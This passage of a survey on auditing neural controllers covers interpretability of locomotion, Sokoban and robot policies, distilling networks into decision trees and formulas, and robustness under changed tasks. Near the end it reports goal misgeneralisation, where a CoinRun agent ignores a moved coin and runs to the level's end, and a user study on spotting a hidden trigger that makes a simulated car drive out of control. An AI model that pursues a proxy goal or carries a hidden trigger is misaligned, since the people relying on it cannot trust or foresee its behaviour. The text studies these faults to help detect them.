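Researchers use clustering to study behaviour over time, which attribution at a single moment misses. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) applies it to a network trained on HalfCheetah-v5, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged runner moves in a vertical plane. The network reads 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the body, six joint angles and nine speeds) and outputs six torques, one each for the thigh, shin and foot of each leg. It has two hidden layers of 256 units each and 71,942 weights in total.

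They trained it with TD3, a reinforcement learning method for continuous commands. TD3 trains two extra networks to estimate how much reward a command will bring, and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the reward. The finished controller scored about 9,668 per episode, close to the roughly 10,000 that the original TD3 paper reported on this task, so it ran competently.

Walking animals and robots alternate between phases such as stance, with a foot on the ground, and swing. Yasui and colleagues recorded 5 episodes of 1,000 steps to see whether the trained controller also produces phases. They used UMAP, a program that places similar states close together, to plot the 5,000 states on a flat map. They grouped neighbouring points, trying every number of groups from 2 to 20, and kept the number that made the next group most predictable from the current one.

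Their measure of predictability is the transition entropy. For each group it is

H = −Σ p·log p

where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next groups, and the total is an average over groups, weighted by their number of states. Phase 7 led to phase 8 in 250 of 251 cases, which gives an entropy of about 0.03. Phase 5 led to phase 0 in 276 cases and to phase 6 in 244, nearly a coin toss, which gives about 0.87. The total was lowest with ten groups.

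| Phase | Posture | States | Usual next phase | Fidelity of the surrogate (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in the air, limbs spread | 764 | 1 (74%) | 0.76 |
| 1 | front leg lands | 622 | 2 (98%) | 0.61 |
| 2 | back leg draws in | 645 | 3 (95%) | 0.70 |
| 3 | back leg draws in further | 621 | 4 (98%) | 0.65 |
| 4 | body leans back | 615 | 5 (87%) | 0.72 |
| 5 | takes off | 546 | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) | 0.90 |
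| 6 | in the air, leaning further back | 260 | 7 (79%) | 0.68 |
| 7 | lands on the back leg or both | 251 | 8 (over 99%) | 0.68 |
| 8 | rises | 324 | 9 (92%) | 0.85 |
| 9 | rises further | 352 | 0 (76%) | 0.82 |

The runner therefore has a short cycle through phases 0 to 5 and a long one through all ten. According to the transition counts, it stays in the same phase for a second step only about 5 per cent of the time, so a phase usually lasts a single control step. The ten phases are more like brief moments in a repeating motion than longer stages such as stance and swing.

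The last column of the table comes from a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network. For each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine, which models each torque as a constant plus a sum of curves, one for each input. An engineer can plot each curve to see how an input such as body height affects the torque on the front foot. R², the share of the variation in the torques that the surrogate reproduces, averages about 0.73 over all the states, leaving roughly a quarter unexplained.

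The fit is worst in phase 1, when the front leg lands. The paper attributes this to the sudden forces of ground contact, which smooth curves can't follow, and argues that the surrogate is still useful if it correctly identifies which inputs matter. That may be enough for a biologist's questions, but the poor fit is a problem for an audit because a wrong torque at landing could do real damage. A sum of separate curves also can't represent the interactions between inputs that ReLU networks can produce.

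The surrogates suggest that height and vertical speed strongly influence the torques while the runner is in the air, and that control of the front foot matters most at landing. Yasui and colleagues also split the phase 5 states into two groups by which phase came next, and fitted a surrogate to each. How fast the body tilts mattered much more in the states that led to phase 6, and they conclude that the controller switches between cycles depending on this rotation.

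They didn't test that conclusion. The body may instead already be rotating too fast for a normal landing, so that it ends up in phase 6 whatever the network commands. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by falsifying only the network's reading of the rotation. If the next phase changed, the network's response to that reading would be part of the cause.

The study analyses states and actions, not the weights or the hidden units. Any other controller that moved the runner in the same way would give the same ten phases. Repeating phases don't require a controller, because some mechanical toys walk down a slope without one. The phases are therefore a property of the closed loop, and the study doesn't establish its claim that the policy "internally acquires" them. The method does work without access to the weights, and reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change its results.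 But the study covers only ordinary running, and an auditor would also want to know about pushes, slips and failed sensors.

### Reading a plan from hidden units

The fullest account of a learned procedure comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network works in a closed loop, like any other controller.

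Researchers have concentrated on a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. The stored numbers carry over from move to move, so the network has a memory. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a version with 1.29 million weights. This network learned through reinforcement learning, without a model of the game's rules, yet it solves more puzzles if it gets extra passes before its first move. The improvement looked like planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also have produced it.

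In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for the plan. For each square, their probe takes the 32 numbers one layer stores there and predicts whether a box will leave that square later in the game, and in which direction. With five possible answers, the probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it is too simple to solve the puzzle itself. They trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 others, where it did far better than a similar probe given the board directly.

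The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Sometimes a route runs into an obstacle and a longer detour replaces it. The routes became steadily more accurate when the researchers held the player still for five steps, which allows 15 extra passes through the layers.

An accurate probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network might not use it. To test whether the information was there, Taufeeque and colleagues scored each probe's predictions from 0 to 100 with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. To test whether the network used it, they edited the stored numbers until the probe gave a different answer, and counted how often the player's behaviour changed to match.

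| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Behaviour changed to match, average | Behaviour changed to match, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case is more lenient because, for a box, the researchers tried all three other directions and needed only one to work without getting the box stuck. Even so, editing what the probe for the next box reads has little effect, although the probe predicts fairly well. An auditor who relied on prediction scores would probably conclude that the network chooses its moves by first picking a box, but there is little evidence that it does.

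A failed edit is only weak evidence of the opposite, though, because the edit may have been poor. The researchers changed the numbers on only one square, so the rest of the board could still hold the old plan. Very strong edits made the player move at random. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

### Changing the plan and checking the prediction

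In a harder version of their intervention test, Bush and colleagues predicted a whole route. They built puzzles that each had a short and a long solution. In 200 of them the two routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers changed its stored numbers to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used, and predicted that the network would take the long route instead.

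This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases with the player's path, depending on the layer edited, and in 56 to 81 per cent with the box's path. Random edits of similar size produced the long solution in about 28 to 34 per cent of the player puzzles and 4 to 32 per cent of the box puzzles. These rates are surprisingly high, and they show that such experiments need a comparison group, because a crude disturbance can produce the predicted behaviour by chance.

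*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) went further and traced how the weights build the plan. The researchers didn't need probes. Each of the network's 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) holds one number per square, and many have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". The researchers classed 59 as path channels, which hold the plan. Of the other 37, some hold the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 have no meaning the researchers could find.

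The planning procedure that they describe works as follows:

1. Weights that read the board activate path channels on squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Small blocks of weights copy this activation to the next square in the channel's direction, so the route grows at both ends. Weaker blocks pass it to a channel for another direction, which makes a turn. Because these are weaker, routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
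3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same blocks spread back along the route. This erases its last steps and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

This account describes the weights, so in principle it applies to every board. The researchers tested several parts of it. Wiping the memory of the path channels at each step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 path channels picked at random. When the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active, as step 4 implies. Over 10,000 moves, editing the channels for the next move changed the player's action as intended about 99 per cent of the time. Editing the channels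 for the player's path worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe, so part of that probe's failure was due to the edit.

The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes tend to fade before they are complete. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the blocks of weights that extend routes, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 board without retraining. This resembles dividing a controller's output to correct for a stronger actuator, except that here someone had to understand the weights to know which ones to change. One demonstration on a large board doesn't establish how often the method works.

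Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the network tends to choose short routes. Its path channels don't represent length, even though training subtracts 0.1 points for every step. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and it then suppresses the other route. They used this finding to make the player take the longer of two routes.

Researchers still disagree about what to call the procedure. Bush and colleagues argue that the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it assigns values to rival plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't carry out an explicit search. In a follow-up a year later, they argued that the strength of the path channels works rather like such a value. For an audit, the name matters less than whether the account predicts what happens after a change, and the two groups' experiments largely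 agree on that.

### Steering robots with billions of weights

Some recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues studied two of these models, OpenVLA with 7 billion weights and a version of π0 with 3 billion.

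Many hidden units in these models add a fixed list of numbers to the running calculation, scaled by how active the unit is. To interpret a unit, the researchers identified the words its list makes the model most likely to output. They sampled ten units per layer and counted a unit as having a recognisable pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 words had something in common. Such units were about as common after the robot training as before, even though that training rewards only movements.

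Häon and colleagues then picked 10 or 20 units whose words related to speed and held their activity at a fixed level. Over ten simulated household tasks with ten runs each, the arm moved on average 28 per cent farther with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. Units associated with "up" had a much larger effect in late layers than in early ones. The researchers report that they could also steer a physical arm after fine-tuning the smaller model on 75 demonstrations at varying heights for one task and 120 at varying speeds for another.

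Few studies have this kind of evidence of cause and effect inside a very large controller, but it covers a tiny part of the behaviour. The experiments changed at most 20 units in a model with hundreds of thousands, and the simulation figures measure how far the arm moved, not how well it did the task. An engineer who knows which units speed up the arm still doesn't know how the model computes where to grasp a cup, or what it will do if the cup is missing.

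### How much of a controller these accounts cover

The detail of the accounts falls sharply as the networks grow.

| Account | Size of network | Did anyone change hidden units to test it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 4 and 6 hidden units | No | Valid only near one operating point |
| Yasui and colleagues | 71,942 weights | No | About a quarter of the variation in torque, and all abnormal running |
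| Taufeeque and colleagues | 1.29 million weights | Yes | 21 of 96 channels without a known meaning |
| Häon and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion weights | Yes | Nearly everything except speed and height |

Researchers understand the Sokoban network much better than the HalfCheetah network, even though it is about 18 times as large, so size doesn't fully explain why a network is hard to understand. This is partly because they have studied the Sokoban network for longer and with stronger methods. Its design also helps. It keeps separate numbers for each square of the board, so a plan shows up as a visible path. The HalfCheetah network has 512 hidden units in no particular arrangement, and nothing in its inputs corresponds to a map. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to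 plan in a generic environment.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used an automatic labelling method on four more Sokoban networks, trained from different random starts, and found path channels, route-extending weights and mutual suppression in all of them. An auditor who knew to look for these features could probably find them much faster in a retrained version, without having to start again. All five networks learned the same game, though, so the finding is little evidence of what happens when the task changes.

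Researchers have not used any of these accounts to predict a physical machine's failure before someone saw it. The closest case is the Sokoban player, where they used their knowledge of the mechanism to make it take the longer route, a mild fault that they caused on purpose. Researchers found the more serious defects in this literature by disturbing a controller from outside. Xu and Tran found their pendulum's lopsided recovery by tapping the rod. The Amidar network's dependence on the displayed score became clear when experimenters altered the score, an idea they got from a saliency map.

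## Experiments with controllers built or rewritten to be readable

Engineers who can't explain a trained network can try using a controller whose procedure they can read instead. Rudin (2018) makes an influential case for this choice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that high-stakes decisions call for models that are readable by design and that explaining an unreadable model afterwards is a poor substitute.

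### The argument for readable models

Her main point is about fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model does. An explanation that matched perfectly could replace the model. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it misleads them in the other 10 per cent of cases.

An explanation can also match a model's answers while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the output of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Their model depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may not use race, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern. When something goes wrong, an engineer who has a model and a separate explanation must debug both.

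Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models must perform worse, calling it a myth at least for structured data with meaningful features. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. She had never come across an application that required a black box, though she accepted that one might exist.

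All these examples are prediction tasks, where an error doesn't change the next input within a hundredth of a second, as it can in control. A pendulum controller that reads an angle and a speed easily meets her condition about meaningful features, but one that reads a camera image doesn't. Her evidence therefore doesn't settle how much performance a readable controller gives up, so researchers have had to measure it.

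### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests. For the pendulum, the first test might be whether the angle is above 0.05 radians, the next might concern the speed, and the last one leads to a leaf, which holds a command. Fitting a tree to a network's recorded commands is easy, but the tree's mistakes can then take the plant to states that the network never visited, as in Ross and Bagnell's argument. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this as follows:

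1. The trained network controls the plant, and the program records each state and the network's command.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree controls the plant, and the program adds the resulting states to the data, labelled with the network's commands.
4. The program draws a new training sample in which states appear more often if a wrong command there would cost more future reward, and fits a new tree to it.
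5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times, and the program keeps the tree that performs best.

Steps 1 to 3 are DAgger, the remedy for copied controllers described earlier. The weighting in step 4 is new. If the worst command loses 150 points at a steep lean and 1 point near upright, the steep lean appears 150 times as often in the sample.

The share of commands on which a copy agrees with its original can be a very bad guide to how well it controls the plant. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary corridor, where the original takes the best route by going left and then down through an exit just before the end. A copy that always goes left agrees with the original in every state but one, yet it misses the exit and gets no reward. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a reward at the other end that is nearly as large as the one for the best route.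 In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

Work since the 2018 results uses much the same approach. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves (about 2,000 nodes), then tried to shrink the trees.

| Study | Task | Size of tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
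|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 |
| Bastani and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Pole on a cart | up to 1,024 leaves | 500 | 488 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Lunar lander | up to 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 |
| Ringer and Tokic | HalfCheetah | up to 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 |
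| Ringer and Tokic | Walker2d, a two-legged walker | up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On simple tasks the tree scores as well as the network or only slightly worse, and on the lunar lander it scored higher, possibly because the network had fitted its training too closely. On the simulated robots the tree scores much worse. The HalfCheetah results also suggest that the gap depends on how good the network is. The 2018 tree came within 5 per cent of its network's score, but that network scored less than half as much as the one Ringer and Tokic copied. They attribute their tree's lower score to the limit on leaves. A bigger tree would probably score higher but be harder to read.

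Their main pruning method removes the branches that the plant visits least often, and keeps each cut only if the average reward stays above a floor. This reduced a pole-balancing tree to six leaves. For one version of the lunar lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90 per cent of the network's reward, one with 126 leaves earned 62 per cent and one with 32 leaves earned 78 per cent, but the scores varied widely from run to run. In a dangerous plant, the method could remove a branch that handles a rare emergency, because that branch looks useless unless the test runs include the emergency.

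Researchers have also tried to find decision trees directly, without copying a network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees aren't the best possible for their size. But researchers can't train a tree by small adjustments, as they would a network, and *SPOT* (2025) notes that the number of possible trees grows so fast with depth that trying them all works only for very small trees.

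### Formulas and short programs

A formula can be much shorter than a tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete controller for MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak motor has to climb out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position p and velocity v:

left = 0.969·p − 30.830·v + 0.575

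no push = −0.205·p + 22.592·v − 0.63

right = −0.763·p + 8.237·v + 0.054

The controller issues the command with the highest score. Near the valley floor, at p = −0.5, it issues "left" if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009 per step and "right" otherwise, except close to the top speed of 0.07. So it mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, which builds up the swing. An engineer can work this out in a few minutes and see that it makes sense.

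Early searches for whole programs did less well. Bastani and colleagues remark that the programs Verma and colleagues found in 2018 performed worse than networks even at balancing a pole. Kohler and colleagues instead fitted about 40,000 linear formulas, trees and very small networks to existing networks, and wrote them out as plain Python code. On classic control tasks, these copies almost always matched the original. On simulated robots and Atari games they performed worse on average, although some fairly simple copies passed the researchers' thresholds for success on HalfCheetah and Pong. None passed on Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 quantities.

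No form of controller was best on every task. A small network balanced simplicity and reward best on the lunar lander, and a tree did on Pong. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how simple a good copy could be. This fits Rudin's claim for plants with a few meaningful sensor readings and her critics' claim for larger plants.

The Atari copies also had an easier task, because Kohler and colleagues gave them the positions of objects instead of the raw image. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) start from the raw image. A neural network reduces it to 16 numbers, and a tree or formula uses those to choose the action. The tree or formula is readable, but the 16 numbers have no agreed meaning. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) prints formulas of this kind for the game Ms. Pac-Man. One is a constant plus a weighted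 sum of eight numbered features. It is barely longer than the MountainCar controller, but an engineer learns nothing about ghosts or walls from reading that x5 has a weight of −0.0083.

### Small and structured networks

In 2020 Lechner and colleagues kept a neural network for camera input but made its control part tiny. Their "neural circuit policy" steers a car along a lane with 19 neurons and 253 connections, and they presented it as auditable. With so few parts, an engineer can draw the entire circuit and record each neuron while the car drives. But the circuit receives 32 features that an ordinary image-processing network computes from the camera picture, so a full audit has to cover that network as well. If that network mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, the car may steer wrongly even when the 19 neurons respond sensibly to their input.

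More recent work divides a network according to the physics of the plant. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained networks to copy a model predictive controller for a simulated nuclear reactor whose output has to follow demand. The controller adjusts the reactor by adding or diluting boron, and it must keep the balance of power between the two halves of the core within 5 percentage points of its target throughout each run.

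The reactor has 14 slow variables, such as the amounts of xenon and boron, and 8 fast ones, such as the power in each part of the core. The controller also receives 30 inputs known in advance, including the planned demand. In the usual design, one block of the network takes in all 52 quantities. Beja-Battais and colleagues gave each group its own block, and a final block combines the results into a command. The network still has more than 10,000 weights, so nobody could read it as they could the MountainCar formulas.

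Over 1,000 simulated runs of 48 hours, the divided network kept the reactor within its limit in 97.8 per cent of runs, compared with 94.1 per cent for a shared network with the same number of internal features and 92.2 per cent for one with twice as many. Here a more structured design improved performance, as Rudin would hope. But the divided network still failed 22 times in 2,000 simulated days, or about once every three months. As in the corridor, closer imitation didn't mean better control. A variant of the divided network copied the expert's commands more closely, yet stayed within the limit in only 95.3 per cent of runs.

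The claim that the divided network is easier to interpret rests on maps of its sensitivities. These maps are tidy partly because of the wiring, since a block that never receives the fast variables can't respond to them. The final block's sensitivity is also concentrated on fewer internal features, which is more informative. The command depends mainly on the boron concentration and the fast variables, which agrees with reactor physics. Beja-Battais and colleagues didn't test whether the maps help anyone predict or find a fault. The simulation, rather than the maps, revealed the failure they illustrate, in which demand suddenly turns from rising to falling after about 15 hours.

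The researchers don't recommend running the network alone. When they used its output only as a first guess for the original controller, which then completed its own calculation, all 1,000 runs stayed within the limit, and the average computing time fell from 348 seconds to 286. Safety then depends on the original controller, so an auditor has much less need to read the network.

### Learning only the gains

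Engineers can also keep a conventional control law and let a network choose its gains. For the pendulum, a network would adjust k1 and k2 as the rod moves. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) compares this approach with a less constrained one on a simulated interceptor missile. Earlier researchers, including Shin and colleagues in 2019, had used reinforcement learning to tune the same kind of autopilot.

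The conventional version is a three-loop autopilot. It computes fin commands from measured acceleration and rotation, using gains that depend on altitude. In the second version, a network adjusts those gains during flight, within a fixed limit. In the third, a network commands fin movement directly. Each figure below is the percentage of 5,000 simulated flights that passed within 25 centimetres of the target.

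| Conditions | Conventional gains | Learned gains | Free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances, target not evading | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evading target, aerodynamic errors up to 10%, slight sensor distortion | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| The same, with aerodynamic errors up to 40% | 60 | 70 | 84 |
| Target acceleration doubled, errors up to 10% | 52 | 53 | 83 |
| New starting conditions and a weaving manoeuvre absent from training | 58 | 54 | 92 |

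Under disturbance, keeping the conventional structure lowers performance by 14 to 38 percentage points compared with the free network. In two of these tests, learning the gains barely helped or made performance worse. But structure may not explain the whole gap. Gaudet trained the free network in three stages, with aerodynamic errors of up to 10, 20 and finally 40 per cent, while the network that learned gains trained only with errors of up to 10 per cent. The network that learned gains also sometimes reached the limit on its gain shifts, which Gaudet takes as a sign that more tuning might have helped. The conventional designs had one advantage, because the simulation gave them both perfect control of roll, while the free network had to control roll itself.

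In return, an auditor could check the structured controller with standard linear methods. Gaudet proposes limiting the gain shifts so that every permitted set of gains has adequate stability margins. The auditor could then verify those margins without understanding how the network picks a set. He suggests certifying the controller this way but didn't carry it out. He also warns that a craft can pass linear checks and still be unstable, because real aerodynamics aren't linear.

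Such a check can also miss instability caused by switching between gains. In the pendulum example with k2 = 0.1, the rod settles near upright if k1 stays at 11 or stays at 20, so both sets of gains pass the linear check. But if a network uses 11 while the rod moves away from upright and 20 while it returns, the rod passes upright about 2.7 times as fast after each half swing, until it falls or the motor reaches its limit. An auditor therefore also needs a limit on how the gains change over time, or a proof that covers the switching.

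### When a tree or formula is too large to read

Kohler and colleagues, following an argument by Lipton, distinguish working out a single command by hand from reading the whole controller. Trees are good for the first task because each state uses only one path. If the HalfCheetah tree with 9,757 nodes were balanced, an engineer could find any command in 13 tests. But at 50 nodes to a page, the tree would fill about 195 pages, and nobody could hold that in mind as a procedure. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is stricter about VIPER's deep trees, accepting that one can always list the rules behind a command but not that a person could do the computation.

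Kohler and colleagues measured how long each controller takes to compute a command and the size of its code. Trees compute commands faster than small networks, but a small network's code can be smaller than a tree's. Both measures are only proxies for how easily a person can read the controller, and a short program with meaningless variables would score well on both.

The right form also depends on the plant. The classical pendulum law with k1 = 20 and k2 = 5 has two numbers. A tree with one fixed torque per leaf would need at least 480 leaves to reproduce it to within 0.5 newton-metres, for leans up to 0.3 radians and speeds up to 1 radian per second in either direction. This is because the largest rectangle one leaf can cover is 0.025 radians by 0.1 radians per second. An auditor who saw only the tree might never notice the simple law behind it.

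Such a tree also behaves differently near upright, because it applies the same torque everywhere inside a leaf. The rod drifts until it crosses a threshold and another leaf's torque pushes it back. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports this for a tree copied from a network that holds a pole at zero. The paper proposes measuring how far the pole strays and how often the force changes direction. Bastani and colleagues avoided fixed commands in one experiment by putting a linear formula in each leaf. With a classical controller as the expert, a tree of three nodes balanced the pole, and they could prove that it was stable close to upright.

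A decision tree that is too long for people to read can still be easy for a computer to check. Bastani and colleagues tested how far the input readings of a Pong controller could change before its command changed. For a 769-node tree, this took under 3 seconds per state. For a neural network, the solver took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour.

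There is little direct evidence on whether readable controllers help people find faults. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people understood trees more easily than equations, while Ringer and Tokic say their own leaf count still needs testing on users. Qian and colleagues asked participants to work out a tree's next action and to rate their trust in a controller after watching it play. But a person can follow a tree correctly to a dangerous command, and a high trust rating for a faulty controller would be a bad result. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) set a task closer to an audit. Participants had to identify a hidden trigger, such as being in a certain lane above another car, that made a simulated car switch from driving normally to driving out of control. They used interactive explanations and videos, so the study doesn't test whether a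 readable controller would have helped.

The 31-node tree for simplified Pong is the best example of fault-finding. It had a perfect average score over 50 games, but a solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action and corrected it by adding one test at the top of the tree. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Although the solver found the fault, the researchers could make such a small repair because they could read the tree.

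### What a copy says about the network it came from

The original network handled the same starting position correctly, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it failed from some other position. The fault in the tree therefore didn't reflect how the network behaved, and the proof about the repaired tree doesn't cover the network either.

A copy is least informative about states outside its data. The three laws for the scalar plant that fit the same data would all produce the same tree, so reading the tree would not show which law it came from. Where data are plentiful, a copy can still suggest what to test, as the phase-by-phase surrogates for HalfCheetah suggested testing body rotation.

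These objections don't apply when a tree or formula replaces the network, because an auditor can examine the controller that runs. But the approval must cover only that tree or formula. If engineers later go back to the network because it scores 8,898 and the tree scores only 5,023, they need a new audit.

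## Experiments on reuse and retraining when the task or the data change

The conditions around an approved controller can change in several ways. Parts wear, someone replaces a camera, the machine moves to another building, or its owner wants it to do a different job. It helps to write the closed loop as three formulas:

reading = h(state, surroundings)

command = π(reading)

next state = f(state, command)

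A change in the plant, such as wear or a heavier load, alters f, so the same command has a different effect. A change in the sensors alters h, so the same state produces a different reading. New surroundings, such as different lighting or clutter, also alter the reading, although the right command often stays the same. A new goal leaves all three formulas unchanged but makes the old commands wrong. Unless the goal is one of the network's inputs, the readings contain no sign that it has changed.

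Researchers have tested trained controllers under all four changes, mostly in simulation, where they can alter one thing and hold the rest fixed.

### New levels and moved coins

Much of the early evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game built to measure how well trained networks perform in new surroundings. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin at the far right. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can make as many as they need.

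Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight networks on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 game levels and a ninth on a practically unlimited set, of which it saw about 2 million. Each network trained for 256 million steps. The researchers then tested each one for 10,000 episodes on levels it had never seen, and repeated the experiment five times. Networks trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially better on their own levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The network with unlimited levels did best. Larger networks also did better on new levels, as did networks trained with some random commands mixed in.

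The kind of variety in training matters as well as the amount, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network on varied game levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The network still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward throughout training, which makes this a case of underspecification.

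To narrow down what the network had learned, the researchers also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The player ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. A second network, trained alongside the first to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Removing the coin did not clearly change those estimates, but a saliency map for them highlighted the coin as well as the wall. An auditor who relied on the map could easily have concluded that the coin affected the estimates.

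A success rate can mislead here as well. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels still collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline player collected it 55.50 per cent of the time because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at staying alive.

### Why competent failure is harder to audit

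When the coin is moved, the player still times every jump well and finishes the level, so its failure is less obvious than falling into a pit or getting stuck. An engineer who monitored collisions, jerky commands or delays would find nothing wrong. Ordinary tests also miss the fault, because the network gets a full score whenever the coin is in its usual place, and someone has to think of moving the coin to expose the problem.

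Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a loss of capability, where the network no longer does anything sensible. They argue that it might be more dangerous, since a capable system with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one causes only accidents. This argument is less convincing for physical machines, because an accident in a reactor or an aircraft can be as bad as anything a competent controller could do. A stronger reason for auditors to worry about goal misgeneralisation is that it is hard to notice.

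They also proposed telling the two failures apart by comparing how probable the observed path would be if the network were heading for some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A memorised route that broke down when the starting point moved got only 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, but an auditor can use the same idea by moving the target alone and then the start alone.

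### Robot policies with high benchmark scores

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, for training and testing the vision-language-action models described earlier. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score above 90 per cent largely from memory.

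The researchers tested three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 runs per task. When they moved objects or changed the task, success rates mostly fell to around zero. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. In one scene the instruction was to put the salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood, and when they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters hardly changed the arm's movement.

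This looks like the moved-coin result, but a second benchmark suggests a more basic fault, at least for π0. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives task completion rates (%) for three of them.

| Change | What it alters | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera moved | Sensors | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
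| Noise or blur in the image | Sensors | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Lighting | Surroundings | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background textures | Surroundings | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
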